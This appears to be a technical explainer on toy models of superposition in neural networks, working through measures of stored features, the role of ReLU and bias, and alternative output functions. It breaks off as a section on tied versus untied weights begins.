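# Which design choices in toy models produce superposition, and which results are artifacts of the setup

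## The standard toy model, its original results and how they are measured

Superposition occurs when a layer of a neural network stores more features than it has dimensions. A layer with m neurons has m activations, which together define a point in an m-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether part of an image contains a horizontal edge or whether a word refers to Martin Luther King. Most research on superposition starts from the linear representation hypothesis, that each feature has its own direction in this space and the layer's activations are the sum of the directions of all the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength.

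A space of m dimensions has at most m mutually orthogonal directions. Any further feature needs a direction that overlaps with some of the others, so reading one feature also picks up part of any overlapping features that are present. This error is called interference. The number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with m, which limits interference to some extent. Sparsity helps more, because most features are absent from most inputs. Only a few out of thousands are present at once, and a nonlinear step at the readout can filter out much of the interference they cause.

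Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network computes by examining its internal parts. This would be easier if each neuron represented one feature, but many neurons, especially in language models, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. Researchers proposed superposition as an explanation. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so some neurons must respond to more than one feature. This remained a conjecture until *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper published by the AI company Anthropic, showed superposition in very small networks trained on artificial data.

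So small a network is useful because it can be inspected completely. The experimenters generate the data, so they know the true features, which nobody knows for a language model, and they can print every weight. But they also have to make a series of design decisions, only some of which have an obvious counterpart in real networks. Much of what people now believe about superposition comes from this one design, so it is important to know which findings would hold under a different one.

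### The model

The input is a vector x with n coordinates, and each coordinate is one feature. Coordinate x_i is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a value drawn uniformly from the interval [0,1]. The firing probability p = 1 − S is the chance that a feature is present at all, so a low p means sparse features. The network first squeezes the n features into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild the input:

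h = Wx

x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here W is a matrix with m rows and n columns, and its column W_i is the direction that stores feature i. The same matrix, transposed, serves as the decoder. The ReLU ("rectified linear unit") replaces every negative number by zero, and b is a list of n trainable biases. For a single feature the output is

x'_i = ReLU(‖W_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j) x_j + b_i)

The first term is the feature's own signal. The sum is the interference, and each of its terms depends on the overlap W_i·W_j between two directions. The n-by-n matrix WᵀW contains all these coefficients, with the signals on the diagonal and the overlaps off it, so researchers usually examine such a model by plotting this matrix. A perfect copy would require WᵀW to be the identity matrix, which is impossible because WᵀW has rank at most m.

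Training adjusts W and b to make the following loss small:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)²

The importance I_i is a fixed multiplier on feature i's squared error. A model with 20 features and 10 dimensions has 220 trainable parameters, according to the blog post *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition*.

Elhage and colleagues gave a reason for most of these choices, though not for all.

| Choice | Reason given in 2022 |
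|---|---|
| More features than dimensions | A network could make use of far more features than it has neurons; language models know of a great many obscure people |
| Sparse inputs | Most positions in an image contain no edge, curve or dog's head, and most words do not refer to any particular person |
| Values uniform on [0,1] | None; they called the choice arbitrary and thought an exponential or power-law distribution just as natural |
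| Importance weights | Some features reduce the loss more than others, as a floppy-ear detector does in a classifier of dog breeds |
| Linear encoder, h = Wx | It follows from the hypothesis that each feature has a direction |
| Decoder tied to the encoder | It leaves no doubt which direction belongs to a feature; the transpose inverts a matrix with orthonormal columns, and W should come close to one; it works in practice |
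| Trainable bias | It can output the average value of a feature that the model drops, and a negative bias can discard small amounts of noise |
| ReLU on the output | Real networks apply an activation function when they compute with features |
| Squared error | No separate reason |
| Optimizer and weight decay | The text names neither |

Some of these reasons are much stronger than others. Sparsity, crowding and unequal importance are based on observations about images and text, whereas the tied decoder is justified largely by convenience. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* explains that if the hidden layer had a bias and an activation function, the transpose would no longer be the obvious recovery matrix, the encoder and decoder would need separate weights, and the picture of WᵀW would no longer describe the model.

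The paper's description of the model does not mention weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every training step. But its example code uses an optimizer with weight decay, according to *Demonstrating Superposition*, a blog post that reimplements the model in C. The post reproduced the paper's best-known picture, five features arranged as a pentagon, using plain gradient descent without weight decay, so at least that result does not depend on it.

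### What the 2022 experiments found

The central result is that the model stores more than m features once the inputs are sparse enough. Elhage and colleagues showed it first with five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the model gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in exactly opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five. A larger run with 20 features, five dimensions and importance falling as 0.7^i showed the same pattern. The less important features began to share dimensions first, and the most important ones kept their own dimensions longest. Without the ReLU, the model never stored more than five features at any sparsity, which makes the output function the first design choice to examine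 as a cause of superposition. The results were essentially the same, at a larger scale, with 80 features and 20 dimensions.

As sparsity and relative importance varied, small models also shifted abruptly between dropping a feature, having it share a dimension, and giving it a dimension to itself. Elhage and colleagues called this a phase change, using the term loosely for any discontinuous change.

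"Toy Models of Superposition" is best known for its geometric results, which come from a model that squeezes 400 features of equal importance and equal sparsity into 30 dimensions. As sparsity rose, the average number of dimensions per feature levelled off at one and again at one half, rather than shrinking smoothly as one might expect. The features formed regular shapes instead of a disordered set of directions. Values for individual features clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a shape: four features in a tetrahedron share three dimensions (3/4), three in a triangle share two (2/3), two in an antipodal pair share one (1/2), five in a pentagon share two (2/5), and eight in a square antiprism, a cube with one face twisted, share three (3/8). The shapes sat in subspaces at right angles to each other, so features in different shapes did not interfere. Several of the shapes are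 also solutions to the Thomson problem, the problem of how charges that repel one another settle on the surface of a sphere.

During training, the space allotted to a feature stayed constant for a while and then jumped to another of these values, and the loss fell suddenly when it jumped.

Elhage and colleagues guessed that superposition itself would carry over to real networks, along with the coexistence of neurons that respond to one feature and neurons that respond to many, and perhaps a link they had found between superposition and adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to mislead a network). They were much less sure about the geometry and the learning dynamics. The shapes seemed to them "too elegant to be true", and they saw a good chance that the shapes were at least partly peculiar to the model. The guess rested on intuition and a rough match with what people had seen in real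 neurons, and they did not test it systematically by varying the design.

Outside researchers replicated the work before it was published. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reproduced the basic demonstration, the phase diagrams and the plot of average space per feature. Tom McGrath of DeepMind reproduced the basic demonstration and the phase diagrams. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced the basic results, the clustering at fractions and the jumps in training. All of them wrote their own code from the description in an early draft. Elhage and colleagues took the agreement as evidence against a quirk or bug in their implementation, and it is good evidence against one. But it has little bearing on whether the results are artifacts of the design, because the replicators used the same data, tied decoder and loss. When Sachan tried other activation functions,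 the phase diagrams looked quite different.

### Counting stored features

The literature uses several measures to compare designs. The simplest is the length ‖W_i‖ of a feature's direction, which is close to 1 if the model stores the feature fully and close to 0 if the model drops it. The squared lengths are then also close to 1 or 0, so their sum ‖W‖_F² (the squared Frobenius norm of the matrix) is roughly the number of stored features. The average number of dimensions per stored feature is therefore about m/‖W‖_F², the quantity that stuck at 1 and 1/2.

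*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) points out two defects in this measure as a general one. It requires knowledge of the true features, which are not known for real networks, and its value can be changed arbitrarily by multiplying all the weights by a constant. The second defect matters for any comparison of designs, because changing the loss or adding a penalty may well change the overall size of the weights without changing their arrangement.

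To find out how much space a single feature gets, Elhage and colleagues defined its dimensionality:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i·W_j)²

The hat marks a vector scaled to length 1, and the sum in the denominator runs over all features, including i. The numerator measures how fully the model stores feature i, and the denominator measures how many features, in effect, lie along its direction. A feature at right angles to all others has D_i = 1. In an antipodal pair, each feature has D_i = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Features the model drops are counted as D_i = 0.

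The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that D_i is the "feature capacity" that Scherlis and colleagues introduced in 2022. Multiplying numerator and denominator by ‖W_i‖² turns one formula into the other. Scherlis and colleagues had proved that the D_i of all features add up to at most m, so D_i can be read as a feature's share of the m dimensions. D_i does not change when all weights are scaled by the same factor. However, a direction of negligible length still scores 1 if nothing overlaps with it, so D_i needs to be read alongside the length.

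Two later measures count features across the whole model. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, use the participation ratio

r = (Σ_i ‖W_i‖²)² / Σ_i ‖W_i‖⁴

If k directions have equal length and the rest have zero length, r equals k. If the lengths vary, r gives an effective number between 1 and n. When r is at most m, the stored features can all be at right angles. When r lies between m and n, some stored features must overlap, and the model still drops others. When r equals n, the model stores every feature. In their trained models with 10,000 features, of which 50 were active on average, r exceeded m at every width they tried, even where a large share of the features had almost no length. A model can therefore drop many features and superpose the rest, which a yes-or-no measure of superposition would not show.

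Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measure superposition more crudely, by the share of features whose direction vectors are longer than 1/2. (Their matrix is transposed, so features are its rows.) A share near m/n means little or no superposition, and a share near 1 means that the model stores almost all the features. In their experiments, lengths clustered near 0 and near 1, so any threshold between the clusters would give about the same answer. That justification fails if a design change spreads the lengths out evenly.

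### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon shows all of these measures at work. Elhage and colleagues obtained it with n = 5, m = 2, equal importance and a firing probability of 0.05. In the idealised version the five directions have length 1 and stand 72 degrees apart. Each feature then has two near neighbours, with overlap cos 72° = 0.31, and two far ones, with overlap cos 144° = −0.81. The squares are 0.095 and 0.655, and the four squared overlaps add up to 1.5. Hence

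D_i = 1 / (1 + 1.5) = 2/5

for every feature, and five times 2/5 is 2, the whole budget. Over all ordered pairs of features the squared overlaps total 5 × 1.5 = 7.5. No arrangement of five unit vectors in the plane can do better. Shi and colleagues give the general lower bound for n unit vectors in m dimensions as n(n − m)/m, which for these numbers is exactly 7.5.

The same calculation for the other two arrangements from the five-feature experiment gives the following values, again with ideal lengths of 1 or 0.

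| Arrangement | D_i | r | Share longer than 1/2 | m/‖W‖_F² | Total squared overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features with a dimension each, three dropped | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 2/5 | 1 | 0 |
| Two antipodal pairs, one feature dropped | 1/2 four times, 0 | 4 | 4/5 | 1/2 | 4 |
| Regular pentagon | 2/5 five times | 5 | 1 | 2/5 | 7.5 |

The D_i sum to 2 in every row, which shows that the model uses its dimensions fully. The sum doesn't show how many features the model stores. Finding that number requires r or the share, and finding the shape requires the individual D_i.

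If only feature 1 is present in the pentagon, with value 1 and all biases zero, the five outputs before the ReLU are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU removes the two large negative errors and leaves the two small positive ones. Negative overlaps account for about 6.5 of the total squared overlap of 7.5, and they do no harm as long as only one feature is present at a time. If features 1 and 3 are both present with value 1, the outputs after the ReLU are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0 and 0, so the largest output is for feature 2, which is absent. Such collisions are rare at a firing probability of 0.05, where about 20% of inputs contain exactly one of the five features and about 2% contain two or more, but with dense inputs the same five directions would be nearly useless.

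### Overlap is not enough

The measures above describe how feature directions lie in space and don't refer to the decoder. Directions can overlap even when the features can't be recovered. Elhage and colleagues defined superposition by geometry alone, saying that a representation exhibits it if WᵀW is not invertible. Taken literally, that condition holds for every model with n larger than m, including one that keeps m features at right angles and drops the rest.

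Shi and colleagues adopt a stricter definition from Prieto and colleagues (2026), with two requirements. Every feature in the set must overlap with at least one other, and a single decoder must recover each of them to a stated accuracy. They measure accuracy by

R_i² = 1 − (mean squared error on feature i) / (variance of feature i)

which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that always outputs the feature's average. Take an antipodal pair of independent features that are either 0 or 1. With a ReLU decoder each has R² = 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 0.95 at p = 0.05, while no linear decoder gets past 0.5. Whether these two features count as superposed thus depends on the accuracy demanded and on the decoder allowed. Overlap, recovery and a count above m together make the useful definition of superposition: more features than dimensions, stored along overlapping directions, and still readable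 to a stated accuracy.

The toy model itself shows why the recovery requirement is needed. In a comment published with the 2022 paper, McGrath solved the case of two features in one dimension exactly, leaving out the bias, and found a solution that the original analysis had missed. When both features are important and not very sparse, their weights can settle near 1/√2 each, pointing the same way instead of opposite ways. For this solution, as for an antipodal pair, D_i is 1/2 for both features, r is 2, and both lengths exceed 1/2. Yet if either feature is present alone with value 0.8, both outputs are 0.4, and no decoder could tell which feature was present. McGrath called these features "confused". A design change that turned antipodal pairs into confused ones would destroy superposition in the useful sense without changing r or D_i.

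Polysemantic neurons are even weaker evidence of superposition, because a rotation can produce them without it. If two features in two dimensions each have their own neuron, W is the identity matrix. After both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, the first neuron carries (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and the second carries (x₁ + x₂)/√2. Both neurons now respond to both features, so they count as polysemantic under the usual test of showing the network many inputs and recording which ones activate each neuron. But there is no superposition, because the two directions are still at right angles. WᵀW is still the identity, each D_i is still 1, and rotating back recovers both features without error.

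In the standard toy model, applying any rotation O to the hidden layer leaves the outputs and the loss unchanged, because (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW. Which features a single hidden coordinate responds to is therefore an accident of training. Real networks often apply an activation function to the hidden layer, which gives the neuron axes a special status and can draw features towards them, but does not guarantee that they line up. The blog post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* treats polysemanticity as the observation and superposition as one explanation of it. The alternatives it gives are features at right angles that do not line up with neurons, features stored in a nonlinear way, and representations with no separate features. Shi and colleagues also cite experiments by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons became polysemantic even though the layer had enough dimensions for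 every feature to have its own. A rise in polysemantic neurons after a design change is therefore not enough to show a rise in superposition.

### Three verdicts on a design choice

A design choice can be tested by changing it in the standard model, retraining and repeating the measurements. If the new model no longer keeps more than m features readable, superposition depends on the original choice. If it still keeps more than m readable, but r or the share of stored features has changed, the choice affects the amount of superposition. If about as many features remain readable, but the values of D_i and the pattern of overlaps differ (for example, antipodal pairs instead of pentagons, or one large tangle instead of separate small shapes), the choice affects only the shape.

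A verdict on a design change holds only for the range of conditions tested. The same change may alter the shape of superposition when features are very sparse and the amount when they are less sparse, and the five-feature experiment shows how much sparsity alone can change a model. The measurements also describe the solution that training reached, which may not be the best one. Shi and colleagues give this caution about the phase diagrams, and it also applies to any comparison where one design is harder to train than the other.

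Whether a result is an artifact depends on what real networks are like. Superposition in the toy model needs sparse inputs, but real features also seem to be sparse, so this dependence is no reason to distrust the result. But Liu and colleagues note that language models train on cross-entropy, which penalizes low probability on the correct next word, and that their inputs and outputs lie in different spaces, whereas the toy model copies its input back into the same space under a squared error. If a finding disappeared when someone replaced the squared error, it would be an artifact, even if other laboratories had reliably reproduced it with the original loss.

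## The output function and the bias

The standard toy model differs from its linear version only in the ReLU at the end, and only the ReLU version stored more features than it had dimensions. The linear version can be solved analytically, and the solution shows what the ReLU must contribute.

### Why a linear output gains nothing

Without the ReLU the output is x' = WᵀWx + b. Whatever W is, the best bias makes the average output equal to the average input. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write it as b = (I − WᵀW)E[x], where I is the identity matrix and E[x] the average input. The bias therefore takes the averages out of the problem, and the loss depends only on how the features vary around them. For independent features with the same variance σ² and the same importance, it is

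L = σ² [ Σ_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} (W_i·W_j)² ]

Elhage and colleagues took a formula of this kind from earlier work on linear networks and named its two parts. The first sum is the feature benefit, which falls as the length of a feature's direction approaches 1. The second is the interference, which rises with every overlap. Because the overlaps are squared, an overlap of −0.3 adds as much interference as one of +0.3.

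The interference always cancels whatever the model gains from an extra feature. WᵀW has no negative eigenvalues and at most m positive ones, λ_1 to λ_m. Written in terms of these, the bracket equals

Σ_k (1 − λ_k)² + (n − m)

which cannot fall below n − m. A model that keeps m features at right angles and drops the rest already reaches this floor, so no arrangement with more features can beat it. Shi and colleagues show that the floor stays at σ²(n − m) even if a linear decoder has its own separate weights.

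When features are equally important, a linear model can reach the same minimum loss with other arrangements than keeping m features and dropping the rest. For example, if the five directions of a regular pentagon have squared length 2/5, both eigenvalues are 1 and the loss is at its minimum. All five directions are nonzero and overlap, but this isn't superposition in the useful sense, because the total recovery is no higher. At minimum loss, each feature's recovery score R² equals ‖W_i‖², and the scores add up to m. The pentagon gives every feature a score of 2/5, while dropping three features gives the other two a score of 1. When importance is unequal, the best linear model keeps the m most important features.

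This is a special case of principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. When errors are weighted equally, the best linear map projects the input onto its top m principal components. Sparsity does not affect the best W, because a lower firing probability only changes σ², which multiplies the whole loss.

The argument assumes independent features. If strong correlations confine the inputs to a few directions, a linear decoder can recover more than m overlapping features. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition.

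### One active feature at a time

With the ReLU in place, the loss no longer reduces to a formula in the overlaps alone. Elhage and colleagues split it by the number of features active on an input:

L = (1 − p)ⁿ L_0 + p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ L_1 + … + pⁿ L_n

Here L_k collects the losses on inputs with exactly k active features. L_0 only penalizes positive biases, since the correct output for an empty input is zero everywhere. For very sparse features the important term is L_1:

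L_1 = Σ_i ∫ I_i (x_i − ReLU(‖W_i‖² x_i + b_i))² dx_i + Σ_{i≠j} ∫ I_j ReLU(W_j·W_i x_i + b_j)² dx_i

with each integral running from 0 to 1. The first sum is again the feature benefit and the second the interference. If the biases are zero, every pair with a negative overlap drops out of the second sum, because the ReLU replaces the negative output by zero and zero is the correct answer for an absent feature. Negative interference therefore costs nothing as long as one feature is active at a time. The ReLU also does no harm elsewhere, because the inputs are never negative and cutting off a negative output can only bring it closer to the target.

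Shi and colleagues illustrate this with three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, so every overlap is −1/2. If one feature is active with value t, the three outputs are t, −t/2 and −t/2 before the ReLU, and t, 0 and 0 after it. The model therefore recovers all three features exactly from two dimensions, whatever the active feature's strength. If all three are active with the same value, their directions add up to zero and the hidden vector is the same as for an empty input, so no decoder could tell the two inputs apart.

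A model that allows no positive overlaps between directions can fit at most 2m of them in m dimensions. The proof picks one direction v and removes from each of the others its component along v. This subtracts from each overlap among them a product of two numbers that are both zero or negative, so no overlap increases. At most one direction vanishes, the one opposite v, because two such directions would overlap positively with each other. The rest lie in m − 1 dimensions, where the same step applies, so each dimension accounts for at most two directions.

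Antipodal pairs reach this limit, which probably explains why the average number of dimensions per feature stayed at 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity. Of the other shapes in the 2022 experiments, the triangle and the tetrahedron stay within the limit, but the pentagon (five features in two dimensions) and the square antiprism (eight in three) exceed it and must contain some positive overlaps. In the run with 20 features and five dimensions, Elhage and colleagues saw positive interference and negative biases appear together, and only at high sparsity, once the models were storing every feature.

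Inputs with two or more active features cause further errors. Interference from these features can add up on one output, and they can distort each other as well as the absent features. Elhage and colleagues suggest that arranging features in separate small shapes helps, since each feature can then interfere with only a few others.

### Two features in one dimension

We can calculate the effect of the ReLU in the smallest case, where two features of importance 1 share one dimension. Each feature is present with probability p = 0.1, with a value drawn uniformly from [0,1], and is otherwise zero. Its mean is p/2 and its mean square is p/3, so its variance is p/3 − p²/4.

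The model can store the first feature exactly and drop the second, with W = [1, 0]. Its best output for the dropped feature is that feature's average, so the loss is the feature's variance, p/3 − p²/4 ≈ 0.031. The output function makes no difference, because no output is negative.

The other option is the antipodal pair, W = [1, −1], with hidden value x_1 − x_2. Under a linear output, the first feature's output has an error of −x_2 and the second's has an error of −x_1. Biases can remove the averages of these errors but not their variances, so the loss is 2(p/3 − p²/4) ≈ 0.062, twice the loss from dropping a feature. Shortening both directions to length 1/√2 halves the loss to 0.031, which gives the tie with dropping a feature found above.

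Under a ReLU output with zero biases, the pair makes an error only when both features are present. If their values are u and v, with u the larger, the outputs are u − v and 0, each too small by v. The square of the smaller of two uniform numbers averages 1/6, so the two squared errors sum to 1/3 on average. Both features are present with probability p², so the loss is p²/3 ≈ 0.0033.

| Arrangement at p = 0.1 | Linear output | ReLU output |
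|---|---|---|
| One feature stored, one dropped | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Antipodal pair, directions of length 1 | 0.062 | 0.0033 |

The ReLU reduces the cost of the pair by a factor of almost 19 and leaves the alternative unchanged. As p rises, collisions become more common and the advantage shrinks. The two arrangements cost the same when

p²/3 = p/3 − p²/4

that is, when 7p/12 = 1/3, or p = 4/7 ≈ 0.57. Below this value the pair is better, and above it dropping a feature is better. The lower of the two losses has a kink at the crossing, where its slope falls from 0.38 to 0.05. This is the sense in which Elhage and colleagues could confirm a first-order phase change in their calculation: the best arrangement switches abruptly from one to the other instead of changing gradually.

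This result does not require uniformly distributed values. Guo and colleagues start from a model of any width that stores m features at right angles, and add another feature in the direction opposite to a stored one. Storing the extra feature lowers the loss by an amount proportional to p, while collisions raise it by an amount proportional to p², so for small p the net effect is always a lower loss. The argument only requires the features to be independent. The distribution of values affects the p at which the two effects balance.

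Prieto and colleagues trained linear and ReLU models on 12 features with a circular pattern of correlations, varying the number of hidden dimensions. The linear models always learned the principal components. The ReLU models learned the same solution with fewer than six dimensions, but learned antipodal pairs with six to ten. Six dimensions are just enough to fit 12 features into antipodal pairs. So a ReLU makes the pairs possible, but a model with correlated features and a narrow layer may still learn the linear solution.

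### What the bias contributes

The bias can work against superposition or favor it, depending on its sign. A positive bias that supplies the average value of a dropped feature reduces the loss from dropping it, which works against superposition. Superposition is favored when the bias is negative, because removing small positive interference reduces the loss from having features share dimensions.

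A bias that supplies a dropped feature's average value reduces the loss from p/3 by p²/4, a share of 3p/4. That share is only 7.5% at p = 0.1, but for dense features it determines whether dropping a feature or using an antipodal pair gives the lower loss. If the dropped feature's bias is fixed at zero, dropping it gives a loss of p/3 and the antipodal pair gives p²/3, so the pair has the lower loss for every p below 1. At p = 0.9 the pair's loss is 0.27, compared with 0.30 for dropping the feature without a bias and 0.098 for dropping it with one. Part of the dense region in which the standard model shows no superposition therefore depends on the trainable bias.

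Guo and colleagues derived the same rule for larger models. The best bias for a dropped feature is its firing probability times its average strength when present. In their trained models with 10,000 equally frequent features, the biases split into two clusters at small widths, one for stored features and one for dropped ones. Once the layer was wide enough to store every feature, all the biases were nearly equal.

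The antipodal pair does not need a negative bias, since it has no positive interference to remove. The pentagon does have some, from the overlaps of 0.31 between near neighbours. Suppose the inputs are so sparse that two features almost never occur together. The average loss on an input with one active feature is then as follows, with all importances equal to 1:

| Arrangement of five features in two dimensions | Average loss |
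|---|---|
| Two antipodal pairs, fifth feature dropped | 0.067 |
| Pentagon without bias, length 1 | 0.064 |
| Pentagon without bias, best length | 0.053 |
| Pentagon with bias −0.2 and squared length 1.2 | 0.018 |

In the last row, a feature with value 1 gives an output of 1.2 − 0.2 = 1, so the longer direction exactly offsets the bias at that value. The interference on a near neighbour falls from 0.31 to 0.17, and disappears when the active feature is below about 0.54. But weaker signals are reduced or lost. A value of 0.5 comes out as 0.4, and anything below 1/6 comes out as zero. Lost signal and remaining interference contribute about equally to the 0.018.

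Elhage and colleagues observed this compensation in trained models that arranged their features in a pentagon. The models learned a slightly negative bias and lengthened the feature directions to make up for it, which moved the points off the unit circle. Elhage and colleagues interpret the distance from the circle mainly as a measure of how much positive interference a feature receives. A length above 1 in such a plot is therefore a side effect of the bias and does not mean that the model stores the feature more than fully.

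Without a bias, the pentagon's advantage over two antipodal pairs is so small that collisions at a realistic sparsity could remove it. No one seems to have published an experiment that retrains the five-feature model with the bias fixed at zero, so it is unclear at what sparsity, if any, the pentagon would still appear. Superposition does not depend on the bias, but the bias clearly affects its shape and how many features fit beyond 2m.

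Negative biases are also common in larger models. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) compared three earlier toy-model papers and found that, with sparse inputs and many more features than dimensions, the learned biases were all close to the same small negative number. The paper explains why this works for features that are either 0 or 1. Suppose all feature directions have length 1, the dot product of any two is between −μ and μ, and k features are active. Before the bias is added, an inactive feature's output is at most kμ, and an active feature's is at least 1 − (k − 1)μ. If there is a gap between these bounds, a single negative bias whose size falls in the gap separates active from inactive features. Multiplying the weights and biases by suitable constants then brings the active features' outputs back to about 1.

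This simple bound assumes that all the interference points the same way, which rarely happens. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that such a bias identifies the active features with high probability when the directions are suitably spread out, features fire at random, and up to about m/log n are active on average. If the bias must work for every possible combination of active features, the limit for the most evenly spaced directions falls to about √m. The features in their proof have no weak values, so the bias erases no small signals, but in the standard model, where values are uniform on [0,1], the same threshold always erases some.

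The bias can also make a stored feature look absent to someone who checks only the output. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) examines features whose outputs stay near zero only because of a negative bias. Such a feature still raises its own score before the ReLU, and restoring the bias partly recovers the ability to tell when it is present, as tests on 100 antipodal models confirmed. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value did not work in these models, because the other feature in an antipodal pair drives the same score below zero, and the absolute value then makes the first feature look present when it is not. Changing the bias only moves the cutoff, so it cannot correct the order when interference gives some inputs without the feature a higher score than inputs with it.

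### The exact solution without a bias

McGrath's exact solution for two features in one dimension leaves out the bias, so it tests what the bias does. To calculate the expected loss for every pair of weights, McGrath split the input distribution into a spike at zero and a uniform part, and replaced the ReLU by restricting the integral to the region where the ReLU's argument is positive. Elhage and colleagues had compared only three candidates: keeping the first feature, keeping the second, or storing both as an antipodal pair.

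Many of the minima resembled one of the three candidates, though often with somewhat different weights. As sparsity changed, some minima moved smoothly between the candidates, which explains a blurred area in the phase diagrams of trained models.

The loss of the "confused" solution, in which both features point the same way, explains why it appears when features are dense. With both weights at 1/√2, each output is the average of the two inputs, and the loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as for dropping one feature and outputting its mean. A model without a bias cannot output that mean, so dropping a feature gives a loss of p/3, and confusing the two always gives a lower loss when they are equally important. The antipodal pair with weights 1 and −1 still has a loss of p²/3, so its crossover with the confused solution is again at p = 4/7. Optimizing the pair's length moves the crossover only slightly,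 to about 0.58.

A trainable bias removes this advantage. When both weights are positive and the biases are zero, the ReLU has no effect, so the confused solution is linear and cannot beat the lowest loss a linear model can reach. A model with a trainable bias can reach that same loss by dropping the less important feature and outputting its mean. The confused solution's place in McGrath's phase diagram therefore appears to depend on the missing bias. Setting b to zero to simplify the model may make a dense model appear to store both features when it has merged them.

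McGrath also found loss surfaces with two separate minima, even after counting mirror-image solutions as one. The range of starting weights that led to the better minimum could be much smaller than the range that led to the worse one, and the switch between antipodal and confused solutions seemed abrupt. McGrath suggested that larger models might have the same structure, in which case the sudden drops in loss during training could be jumps from one minimum to another.

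### Other output functions

The argument above relies on only one property of the ReLU, which is that it treats positive and negative numbers differently. The two-feature case shows how far other nonlinear functions share this property. The next table gives the average loss on an input with one active feature, using the best lengths for each arrangement. It again assumes very sparse inputs and zero biases.

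| Output function | Antipodal pair | One stored, one dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Square | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| GELU | 0.022 | 0.168 |
| ReLU | 0 | 0.167 |

The GELU, which many language models use, is a smooth relative of the ReLU. It multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that input. It lets a little negative interference through and slightly distorts the signal, but the antipodal pair remains far better than dropping a feature. A nonlinear output function isn't always enough, though. Squaring discards the sign, so without a bias both members of the pair receive the same output and the pair gains nothing. A bias can change this by moving the inputs onto one side of the parabola, where squaring distinguishes the two signs.

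*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022), from Redwood Research, provides the main experimental comparison. They trained the standard toy model and a model of their own, which computes a single weighted sum of its inputs instead of copying them. They tested square, ReLU and GELU functions in both models, with six features in three dimensions and in five. They varied the sparsity and the importance of one feature and recorded the share of a dimension it received. When they changed the function in their own model, they also changed it in the target.

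Sachan suggested, from the differing phase diagrams in the first replication, that some functions induce more polysemanticity than others. Scherlis and colleagues were later more cautious. In Redwood's own model, all three functions gave broadly the same result, with an abrupt switch between no dimension and a full one when features were fairly dense, and a smoother transition through shared dimensions when they were sparse. For the square, they could derive the boundary from the fourth moment of the feature values. The two models differed more than the functions did. In the standard model, the feature received almost exactly half a dimension across a wide region, which they attribute to antipodal pairs, while in Redwood's the share changed steadily. They conclude that some aspects of the phase diagram depend on the function, the model or both.

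With six features in three dimensions, the standard model kept a feature in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others, but it didn't with five dimensions. The limit of 2m features in m dimensions may explain the difference, at least for the ReLU. Three dimensions can hold all six features as antipodal pairs without positive interference. If one feature had a dimension to itself, the other five would have to share two dimensions, which can hold only four features without positive interference. With five dimensions, the other five features would still have four dimensions to share, which is enough.

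This is limited evidence that superposition doesn't depend on the exact form of the ReLU. The models are tiny, and the second differs from the standard one in its task as well as its output function, so we can learn little about the output function alone by comparing them. Antipodal pairs, however, may well be prominent only in a model that copies non-negative features through a one-sided function.

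JumpReLU and top-k would be natural candidates for a new test. Both are used in sparse autoencoders, which are networks that researchers train to recover feature directions from another network's activations. Many sparse autoencoders now use something other than a plain ReLU. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines both functions. JumpReLU passes a number on unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise outputs zero. Top-k keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Neither shrinks the values it keeps, whereas a ReLU with a negative bias lowers every value by the same amount.

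In the standard toy model, this difference would probably change the shape of superposition a good deal. For the very sparse pentagon, a JumpReLU output with a threshold of 0.31 removes all the interference and loses only the signals below 0.31. Its average loss is about 0.010, compared with 0.018 for the ReLU with a bias of −0.2. A top-1 output would make no error when only one feature is active, because if all directions have the same length, the active feature always has the largest score, however close its neighbours are. Any number of features could then share two dimensions without error, as long as no two were active together. The repulsion between directions that produces regular shapes under a ReLU would come entirely from inputs with more than one active feature.

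These are calculations for ideal arrangements, and no one seems to have published a version of the standard toy model trained with either output. The closest experiment is in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features and finds JumpReLU nearly equivalent to BatchTopK, a form of top-k that applies its limit across a batch of inputs. But the features in that data are already in superposition, and the function is part of the autoencoder that tries to extract them, so the result does not show which arrangement a network would learn if its own output used that function. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) also concerns extraction, and recommends reading features out of superposition with functions that remove only small errors instead of with the ReLU.

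The softmax, which language models use to turn scores into probabilities, has not been tested in isolation as the toy model's output function. Its outputs are all positive and add up to 1, so it cannot reproduce an all-zero input or several features with independent strengths. Using a softmax therefore also means changing the model's target, and usually the loss, so a difference in superposition cannot be attributed to the output function alone.

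## Tied or untied weights

The standard toy model reads feature i along W_i, the same direction that stores it. An untied model has a second matrix V of the same shape as W, and reads feature i along the column V_i:

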